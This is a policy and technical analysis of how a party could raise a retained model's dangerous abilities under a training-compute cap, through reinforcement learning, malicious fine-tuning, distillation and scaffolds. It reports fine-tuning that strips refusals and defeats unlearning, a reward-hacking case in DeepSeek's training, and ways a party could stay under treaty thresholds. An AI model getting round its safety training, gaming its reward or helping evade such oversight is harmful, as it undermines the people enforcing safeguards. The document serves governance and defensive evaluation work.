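This estimate leaves out the extra computation needed to look back over a long text, which could add a third or more. Scaling up from R1-Zero to the whole of R1 gives roughly 3 to 4 × 10^22. The true figure is therefore probably between 3 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23, more likely in the lower part of that range. The run would have needed approval under the MIRI draft, but it could well have stayed below the prohibition threshold. A party trying to stay below the threshold could have made sure by stopping early. These figures cover only the final runs, so they exclude DeepSeek's earlier trial of the method on a model with 30 billion weights.

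### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on finding out how RL scales. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, set aside 1,000 problems for testing, and measured the average share of correct answers every 100 steps. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well. If R₀ is the score at the start, C the compute spent so far and A the ceiling that the score approaches, then

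score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the standard version of their recipe, the fit gave A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid ≈ 2,500 chip-hours. The model would have about 93 per cent of the possible gain by 10,000 chip-hours and about 99 per cent by 25,000. It would still get about four in ten of these problems wrong, however long the run continued.

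The ceiling depends on the recipe and the model. Larger training batches raised it to 0.645, and so did letting the model write longer answers. A larger model had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the small model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. In an early version of the recipe, the seemingly trivial change of using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 between identical runs, so these differences are mostly real.

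The results are somewhat helpful to inspectors. In the longest run, of 100,000 chip-hours, a curve that the researchers fitted to the first half correctly predicted the second half. Testers might therefore learn a good deal about what 10^23 FLOP of RL would do to a retained model by running only a fraction of it. The prediction holds only for the same recipe and similar problems, though. A party planning a breakout could also use the same curves to avoid wasting chips on poor recipes.

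#### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about RL. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he calls it extremely inefficient for frontier models. His example is Grok 4, which xAI post-trained with roughly 10^26 FLOP. He thinks this did not improve the model very much, though he admits the evidence is inconclusive.

Ord's fuller argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. At the rate shown for RL, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord then adds existing estimates of how inference trades off against pretraining, and concludes that RL compute would have to grow about a millionfold to match the gain from one step in the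 GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute.

He attributes this to how little information the reward contains. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and get a reward that depends only on whether the final answer was right. He also argues that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from their new ability to use about thirty times as much reasoning effectively. With answer length held fixed, RL helped noticeably less. On this view, a party attempting a breakout by RL would need compute for the longer reasoning every time it used the model.

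A few readers disputed Ord's view that pretraining had stalled. One pointed out that GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and scored ten times as high on a software repair test. OpenAI may have turned to RL simply because it was the cheapest way to get the next improvement. The same reader argued that what developers scale matters as much as how far they scale it, since they keep improving their data.

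A further weakness is that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the rates from the spacing on those axes. His forecast that the gains from RL that take little compute were nearly exhausted also dates from October 2025. Frontier models have continued to improve since then, but developers seldom publish how much RL they use, so it is hard to tell whether his rate still holds.

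Khatri and colleagues found that going from 20 to 80 per cent of the possible gain takes only about four times the compute. They measured one small model's progress towards its own ceiling on problems much like its training problems, whereas Ord looked at absolute scores on a competition. Their results seem to conflict, but both can be right if early RL helps a great deal and later RL helps little. That would be a problem for a training cap, because a limit of 10^23 FLOP blocks the large, inefficient runs but may let through the small first run that produces most of the gain.

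### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts will look incapable in an ordinary test. With 128 attempts, it has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^128) of solving the problem at least once. If RL raises its success rate to 60 per cent, its test score will jump, but it would be odd to say that the model has learned to solve the problem. To distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of existing ones, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

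*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With one attempt per problem, the RL models solved more problems. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. Another RL model started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME but lost its lead as the number of attempts increased.

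Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. Each model had solved 25 of these. The original model gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of its 25, and the RL model for 23. They also found that the original model assigned reasonable probabilities to the solutions its RL version produced. They conclude that RL, as practised then, makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but that the model loses some others because it concentrates on what has earned rewards.

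DeepSeek's account of R1 fits this quite well. V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and also web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, which RL could pick out and strengthen.

Other researchers disagree. In work called ProRL, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of reasoning tasks for much longer than was usual, about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues report that the model found solution strategies beyond those of the original and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. The dispute continued in June 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title supports the view that training can produce new abilities. A curriculum presents tasks in a planned order,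 typically from easy to hard. This could plausibly help because a model that never solves the hard tasks gets no useful reward from them, but practice on easier ones may raise its success rate enough for it to start learning from the hard ones.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough attempts, so "new" has to mean something like "out of reach at any feasible number of attempts". They used up to about a thousand attempts for most purposes. If RL raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, the ability is new for all practical purposes, even though the original model could in theory have found the answer by chance.

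The two sides also tested different models and training runs. Most of the models that Yue and colleagues compared had between 7 and 32 billion weights, and one of the programming models had only 832 steps of RL. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and practice on tasks with several rounds of action might produce new abilities. But a strategy that is new to a model with 1.5 billion weights may be familiar to one with several hundred billion. The evidence so far favours Yue and colleagues for short runs on mathematics and programming problems, but it doesn't settle the question for long runs on large models.

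#### What each answer would mean for breakout

If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, inspectors can estimate its limit without doing the training. They could give a retained model a thousand attempts at each of a thousand dangerous tasks and count how many tasks it completes at least once. With answers of 10,000 tokens, this would take about 7 × 10^20 FLOP on a model the size of V3, less than one per cent of the post-training limit. If the model never succeeded, a short RL run on those tasks would probably not teach it to do them. Each task needs an automatic check, so the method works in the areas where RL works best.

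Reliability is still important. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a fifty-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time. Many of the tasks that worry governments require long sequences of steps, and an agent that fails partway through a real attack may not get another chance.

If long RL runs add new abilities, sampling a model gives only a lower bound on what it could do after RL, and an agreement has to rely on limiting the training or restricting the weights. The limit in the MIRI draft might not be low enough, because a run like ProRL would fit under it. Even at full speed, 16,000 hours on H100-class chips would be less than 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

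If Yue and colleagues are right, prohibiting RL altogether would have less effect than one might expect. A party that can check answers automatically could have the original model make a hundred attempts and keep one that passes. This would take extra inference compute on every task, while RL would take extra compute once, during training. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's answers, unlike RL, does extend the range of problems a model can solve.

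### Models that have already had a great deal of RL

R1 began from weights with little or no RL, so its results show the effect of a first large round of RL. By 2026 most frontier models had already had that much RL and much more. Khatri and colleagues note that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between Grok 3 and Grok 4. By the estimate Ord uses, xAI used about as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

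Ord's rate, an increase from 20 to 80 per cent for 10,000 times the compute, is 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. The table uses this rate to roughly estimate how much a party could still gain by adding 10^23 FLOP of RL to a model, on tasks like those it has already been trained on.

| RL compute already spent | Total RL compute grows by a factor of | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
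| 10^22 FLOP | 11 | 16 points |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2 | 4.5 points |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 | 0.6 points |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.001 | Less than 0.01 points |

The rate comes from one mathematics competition, so it is rough, but the pattern would hold even if the rate were considerably wrong. More of the same RL, within the cap, would barely improve a model like Grok 4.

A model would have more room to improve on tasks that the developer left out of training. Companies have commercial reasons to train on programming and office work, and good reasons not to train on weapons or sabotage. However much RL a model has had in mathematics, it may still be near the start of its learning curve on a neglected task. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much the earlier training carries over to such tasks. If it carries over well, the finished model is already dangerous and has less left to gain, but otherwise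 a short run on the neglected task could make a large difference.

The limit on post-training would restrict practice on long agent tasks much more than practice on short puzzles, because each long attempt uses more compute. Suppose a frontier model uses 200 billion weights on each token, which is only a guess at a typical size. At ten FLOP per weight, 10^23 FLOP would be enough for about 5 million answers of 10,000 tokens, roughly as many as R1-Zero wrote in its whole training run. If each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, the token budget METR gave its agents, the same compute is enough for only 100,000 attempts, or about 6,000 groups of 16.

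A party can also raise the performance ceiling without more compute by using a better training recipe. The MIRI draft's ban on algorithm research would not stop a party from using recipes that are already public, such as the one Khatri and colleagues published in full.

A model with a lot of pretraining and little RL may be the most promising starting point for a breakout. GPT-4.5 is a possible example. OpenAI released it in early 2025 without training it to reason at length, and soon withdrew it. Larger models had higher ceilings in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, so heavy RL on such weights might achieve more than the same RL on a smaller, finished product. Companies also tend to keep the raw pretrained versions of their models. An inventory of retained weights should therefore record how much RL each version has had, and on what kinds of tasks, as well as its current test scores.

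### Tasks, checkers and staff

Compute was one of the cheaper inputs to R1. For the reasoning training, DeepSeek also needed about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not grade them reliably.

Making a checker can take considerable work. The official tests for several thousand programming problems from public contests were secret, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated new tests. It discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that caught known incorrect solutions. A retained model can evidently do part of this work, which makes the shortage of tasks less of an obstacle than it would have been a few years ago. But the method still depended on a large stock of correct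 and incorrect human solutions, which may not exist for a secret weapons programme.

DeepSeek's paper lists 18 core contributors and well over a hundred others. Separate groups worked on mathematics, programming, logic and the software that kept hundreds of chips in use, and human annotators rewrote and checked the model's reasoning. A second group would need fewer people because it could start from the published method, but it would still need people who can tell when a run is going wrong. Khatri and colleagues' basic starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours because too many answers hit the length limit. With another published method, training sometimes collapsed without warning. Going back to a saved copy of the weights fixed the small model, but repeated attempts to fix the large one failed.

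#### When the reward is wrong

RL makes the model better at earning the reward, which may not be what the developer wanted. A model can earn a high reward without doing the intended task well, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek ran into this when it used a second model to judge how helpful the answers were. The judge's scores kept rising while performance in programming contests fell. DeepSeek responded by limiting such rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of RL. It used no judge models for mathematics and programming.

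A party attempting a breakout would face the same problem with less time to notice it. If its checker has a flaw, the party may use its whole compute allowance teaching the model to exploit it. Unlike a company, though, it would not need the model to be pleasant, produce readable output, or do anything well apart from the one task.

#### Transfer to tasks that are hard to check

The intermediate versions of R1 show that practice in reasoning helped with other questions that have definite answers, but did little for tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. In the first round of RL, which rewarded reasoning and consistent use of one language, scores rose from 59 to 74 per cent on AIME and from 74 to 84 per cent on a broad test of academic knowledge. On two tests of open-ended writing and conversation, graded by another model, one score rose by only 6 points and the other fell by 4. Scores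 on the same two tests rose by 25 and 17 points in the final round, when DeepSeek rewarded helpful answers directly.

Training on two checkable subjects at once seems to work reasonably well. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on both mathematics and programming, it improved steadily at each, and its ceiling in mathematics was the same, within the margin of error, as with mathematics alone. A party could probably train several checkable skills in one run, although it would have to divide the compute between them.

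Guo and colleagues expect RL to surpass human ability at any task whose results can be checked reliably, and regard the remaining tasks as an open problem. Dangerous abilities differ greatly in how easily they can be checked. A program can check within minutes whether an intrusion into a test network worked. Some AI research has a similarly clear test, which is whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but this may take a training run that itself counts towards the cap. In biology, a plan that looks good on paper may fail in the laboratory, and each check takes materials, skilled people and days or weeks. Guo and colleagues suggest that future systems might use real chemical or biological reagents to validate their results, but an RL run on the scale of R1-Zero would need millions of such checks.

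## Fine-tuning a retained model for a specific dangerous ability

A party that cannot build an automatic checker for a task may still be able to fine-tune a model on examples of the task done well, such as laboratory notes, expert reports or a stronger model's answers. This usually needs much less computation than reinforcement learning because it doesn't require generating and scoring millions of attempts, but what the model learns depends heavily on the examples.

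### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining, except that the text is a much smaller set of prompts with good answers. In full fine-tuning, the training program can adjust every weight, which takes a lot of memory because the program also has to store the latest correction to each weight and running averages of earlier corrections.

Someone with few chips can train an adapter instead. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a widely used kind, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, A and B, and the model then uses

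W + α × B × A,

where α is a scaling factor. If W has n_out rows and n_in columns, full fine-tuning adjusts n_out × n_in numbers. The adapter has only r × (n_out + n_in), as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, where r is the width of the thin matrices. *PLoRA* (2025) searches values of r between 8 and 128. With r = 16 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers and the matrix 16.8 million. On GPT-3, *LoRA* cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory by a factor of three, with results as good as those of full fine-tuning.

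Adapters save less computation than memory. Each token still passes through the frozen weights, and the corrections pass back through them, so training takes roughly four FLOP per weight per token instead of six. After training, the user can permanently add B × A to W, and the model keeps its original size and shape.

### The compute for one run

Fine-tuning is cheap mainly because it uses so few tokens. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than any comparable study they knew of. Full fine-tuning on this scale takes

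6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

The fine-tuning ran for 17 hours on two chips. It used about 1/800 of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and about 1/8,000 of the draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training. Pretraining the same models on 550 billion tokens took about 1,800 times as much compute. At the speed the draft assumes, its largest unmonitored cluster, sixteen H100s, would finish the fine-tuning in about thirteen minutes.

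Using a larger model makes little difference. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so training it on the same text would take 6.8 × 10^19 FLOP, still under one per cent of the monitoring threshold. A party would need about 45 billion tokens of examples to reach the threshold with a model of that size. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, but a threshold that high will also miss most deliberate fine-tuning.

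### What the examples can add

The easiest use of fine-tuning is to restore behaviour that a developer has suppressed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also try "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget a subject. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning tends to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, and researchers have broken the best methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure of fewer than 100 examples for breaking techniques meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. This kind of fine-tuning doesn't add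 to what the model already knew, so once the model answers every question, more examples of compliance don't make it more capable.

Adding knowledge is harder because somebody has to supply it. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 documents from a project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and those documents were a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. They expect dangerous material to be harder to collect, because some of it may be secret and experts have never written some of it down. If the knowledge is in a searchable document, a party may not need to train on it, since it can put the document in the prompt.

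In distillation, a stronger model writes the training examples in place of human experts, which makes them cheap. Copying those answers gives the weaker model no obvious way to surpass the stronger one, and it may learn little about problems that the examples don't cover. Within those limits the method can work well, as the results from Yue and colleagues and from Microsoft show. Under a training cap, distillation would therefore spread the abilities of the strongest retained models more than it would add to them. A party could also save many of a model's answers and keep training on them after the model itself was gone.

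### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI made the most thorough public attempt to make an open-weight model dangerous. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They call their method malicious fine-tuning, although most of it was reinforcement learning.

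A short training run that rewarded compliance brought the refusal rate close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general tests.

For biology, the researchers gathered public and in-house question sets, made new practice material and trained the model to use a web browser. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had made training data for that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and the removal of refusals, so the training seems to have taught the model fairly little biology.

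OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" threshold. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point higher on the other. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 with browsing.

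On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The researchers had not given these other models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what anyone could already download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

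The cybersecurity training achieved even less. After the model practiced on 264 competition challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attacker must chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures happened because the model mismanaged its time, misused its tools or gave up too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

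In this part of the study, OpenAI also tested distillation by fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and saw no improvement. This contrasts with the earlier successes, but the solutions came from the easier challenges and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent, so it may have had little left to learn from them.

The small gains are unsurprising for a model that had already had so much reinforcement learning. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a reassuring result, but it had better training methods than almost any adversary. It acknowledged that its data covered only some of the relevant skills, that its scaffolds were simple, and that it did not try pretraining the model further on the hazardous documents it had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing models. A series of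 small additions could push open-weight models past the danger threshold without any single release appearing responsible.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A few examples cannot restore knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pretraining several models. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities. On questions without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

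The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000. But they answered questions much better when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no combination of defences held up when the researchers used both fine-tuning and such passages.

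O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost, so they place more hope in good data being hard to get. Their models were also weak, scoring about 50 per cent at the end of training on a multiple-choice test where always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so the researchers removed the easily guessed questions before measuring anything.

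OpenAI had less encouraging results with filtering. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without this reduction. Halving a dataset is a much milder measure than removing a subject, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it can separate offensive from defensive hacking, which require mostly the same knowledge.

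#### Newer methods

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was only about one-thirtieth. These figures measure how slowly a model learns medicine from the filtered text, and an adversary who has medical text can teach it much faster. Larger filtered models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover the ability.

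In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every fifty ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of fine-tuning a model with about a billion weights needed to match an unfiltered one on medical articles. It needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million when suppression was added.

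Even with that twentyfold improvement, the fine-tuning takes little compute. By the same formula as before, training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. However, the suppressed model's recovery on medical articles did not mean it had recovered completely. After about eight times as much fine-tuning, it still did worse than the filtered model on medical questions. Resistance also grew with model size in these experiments, but nobody has yet shown that the trend continues to models hundreds of times larger.

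A re-test has since cast doubt on the original result. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that in a short run, a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* could learn its training questions about as well as the unfiltered one, though it scored somewhat lower on new questions (54 against 60 per cent). They argue that a model that lacks information won't necessarily be slow to recover it. With only three runs per condition, the gap on new questions is too uncertain to show how much protection remains. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also raises doubts about filtering in models trained on genetic sequences, reporting that fine-tuning may recover abilities which the developers of one such model, Evo 2, had tried to filter out.

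An agreement could require developers to filter the pretraining data of new models trained within the cap, at little cost. Filtering cannot be applied to existing models, which have already been pretrained, and unlearning is a poor substitute.

### From test scores to a laboratory

All of these studies measured answers to questions, predictions of text or performance in simulations. Even large studies with human participants often assess only written work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had 527 non-specialists write attack plans with a model's help and 67 experts judge them, but nobody carried the plans out.

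*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

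The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, as did five of the 76 without it, which was not a significant difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 against 55 per cent), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

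With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes it unlikely that those models give novices a very large benefit, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

o3 was among the models on offer, and OpenAI's training had brought gpt-oss to about o3's level on SecureBio's tests. Scores at that level evidently did not turn many amateurs into competent virologists in eight weeks. But the models date from mid-2025, nobody had fine-tuned them for the tasks, and many participants struggled to get accurate answers out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst case. It is also a poor guide to a state programme, whose trained biologists could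 spot a model's mistakes and would already have the manual skills that the novices lacked.

### Which gains a FLOP limit can prevent

The table compares some of these runs with the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. The last row is a hypothetical large distillation run with as many examples as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, at a high estimate of 10,000 tokens each.

| Fine-tuning run | Tokens | FLOP | Share of 10^22 |
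|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring suppressed medical knowledge, 1 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) | 2.1 million | 1.3 × 10^16 | 0.0001% |
| Teaching biology to a filtered model, 6.9 billion weights (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million | 1.3 × 10^19 | 0.1% |
| The same text on a model the size of V3 | 305 million | 6.8 × 10^19 | 0.7% |
| Copying 800,000 answers into a model the size of V3 | 8 billion | 1.8 × 10^21 | 18% |

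Every run stays below the threshold at which a developer would have to report it. Lowering the threshold would not help much. It would have to cover what a single H100 can do in an afternoon to catch O'Brien and colleagues' biology run, and inspectors would then have to watch a large share of the world's universities and small companies. A FLOP limit offers practically no protection against a narrow ability that the model almost has, or that a few thousand good documents can teach. Any protection comes from the scarcity of the documents and the difficulty of the physical work.

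To make a model generally better at planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes, a party needs good examples across a great many tasks, and getting them is a bigger obstacle than compute. Hiring human experts to produce that many would be slow and expensive, and OpenAI's attempt to use a stronger model's solutions achieved nothing in cybersecurity. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, is the most likely way around this when the other model is far stronger. But a party that can put millions of questions to a far stronger model can usually have that model do the work, and would mainly want to distil it if the model refused the task or access might end.

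## Scaffolds and extra inference compute

The quickest option for a party that already holds strong weights is usually to use the model without further training, building better software around it and letting it use more computation on each task. Neither method changes the weights, so a limit on training FLOP doesn't apply. The party also doesn't have to collect training examples or risk a failed training run.

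### What a scaffold does

A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold is an ordinary program that carries out the commands in that text and returns the results to the model. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, along with the code for the scaffold it used. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how the scaffold works, and problem 74 in the benchmark is a good example of its use.

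The problem concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough to colour its points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some infinite graphs need infinitely many colours, even though removing a few lines from any finite piece would make that piece bipartite. The model has to prove or disprove this in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

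The scaffold first sends the model the problem and a description of the available tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, perhaps to run a short program that tests small graphs. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model, which writes its next command. This loop continues until the model has a valid proof or reaches a limit of $300 or 72 hours.

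The tools include a command line, a text editor, algebra software, and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Another tool reports how much time and money remain.

After some hours, the text may become too long for the model's context window, which is the most text it can read at once. Some scaffolds then delete the oldest part, while others use compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier text with a summary. The experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used compaction whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. Epoch's scaffold also has a persistent memory and a to-do list, where the model can record, for instance, which approaches to problem 74 have failed.

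The model can hand part of the work to a sub-agent, usually another copy of the same model with an empty context. A sub-agent might spend an hour trying to prove one intermediate step and then return only the result, so its failed attempts don't fill the main agent's context.

Finally, a separate program checks the proof and accepts it only if it establishes exactly the stated conjecture, or its negation, without adding assumptions. The checker runs outside the part of the system that the model can alter, so the model can't pass by tampering with it.

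A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218. It showed that Erdős and his colleagues had guessed wrong. Three colours are always enough if the number of lines one may remove grows slowly enough with the size of the piece.

### The same model in two scaffolds

The best evidence of how much a scaffold can matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules by experimenting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the text when it gets long.

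The best scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. These came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts, so it is fairer to compare the scaffolds within each row of the table.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
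|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still did far better with the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard scaffold. In these games, retaining earlier work improved performance more than extra reasoning about each move.

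OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the text passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own model and promoting its own software, but ARC Prize's later results support the same conclusion.

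Most scaffold changes produce much smaller gains. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that adding sub-agents, memory and the library of papers to a basic agent with few tools made no difference on a related set of open conjectures. METR's improved tools had also added little to GPT-4's performance. The ARC-AGI-3 gain was so large because the Standard scaffold removed something OpenAI had trained the model to rely on. A test of a retained model should therefore use at least the developer's own scaffold, or it may miss abilities that ordinary users can already use.

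Rebuilding a scaffold would not delay a competent party for long. Someone who runs the weights directly can see and store all of the model's reasoning, and strong models can write some of the software themselves. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then programs to handle combat and predict where the guards would move. Automating the design of a whole scaffold seems harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to improve their research scaffold using logs of earlier failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, but the underlying problems remained.

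### Longer reasoning, search and parallel agents

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let one attempt run longer. The model can then try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, which reinforcement learning has taught recent models to do fairly well. A party can also divide the same compute among several independent attempts and keep the best result.

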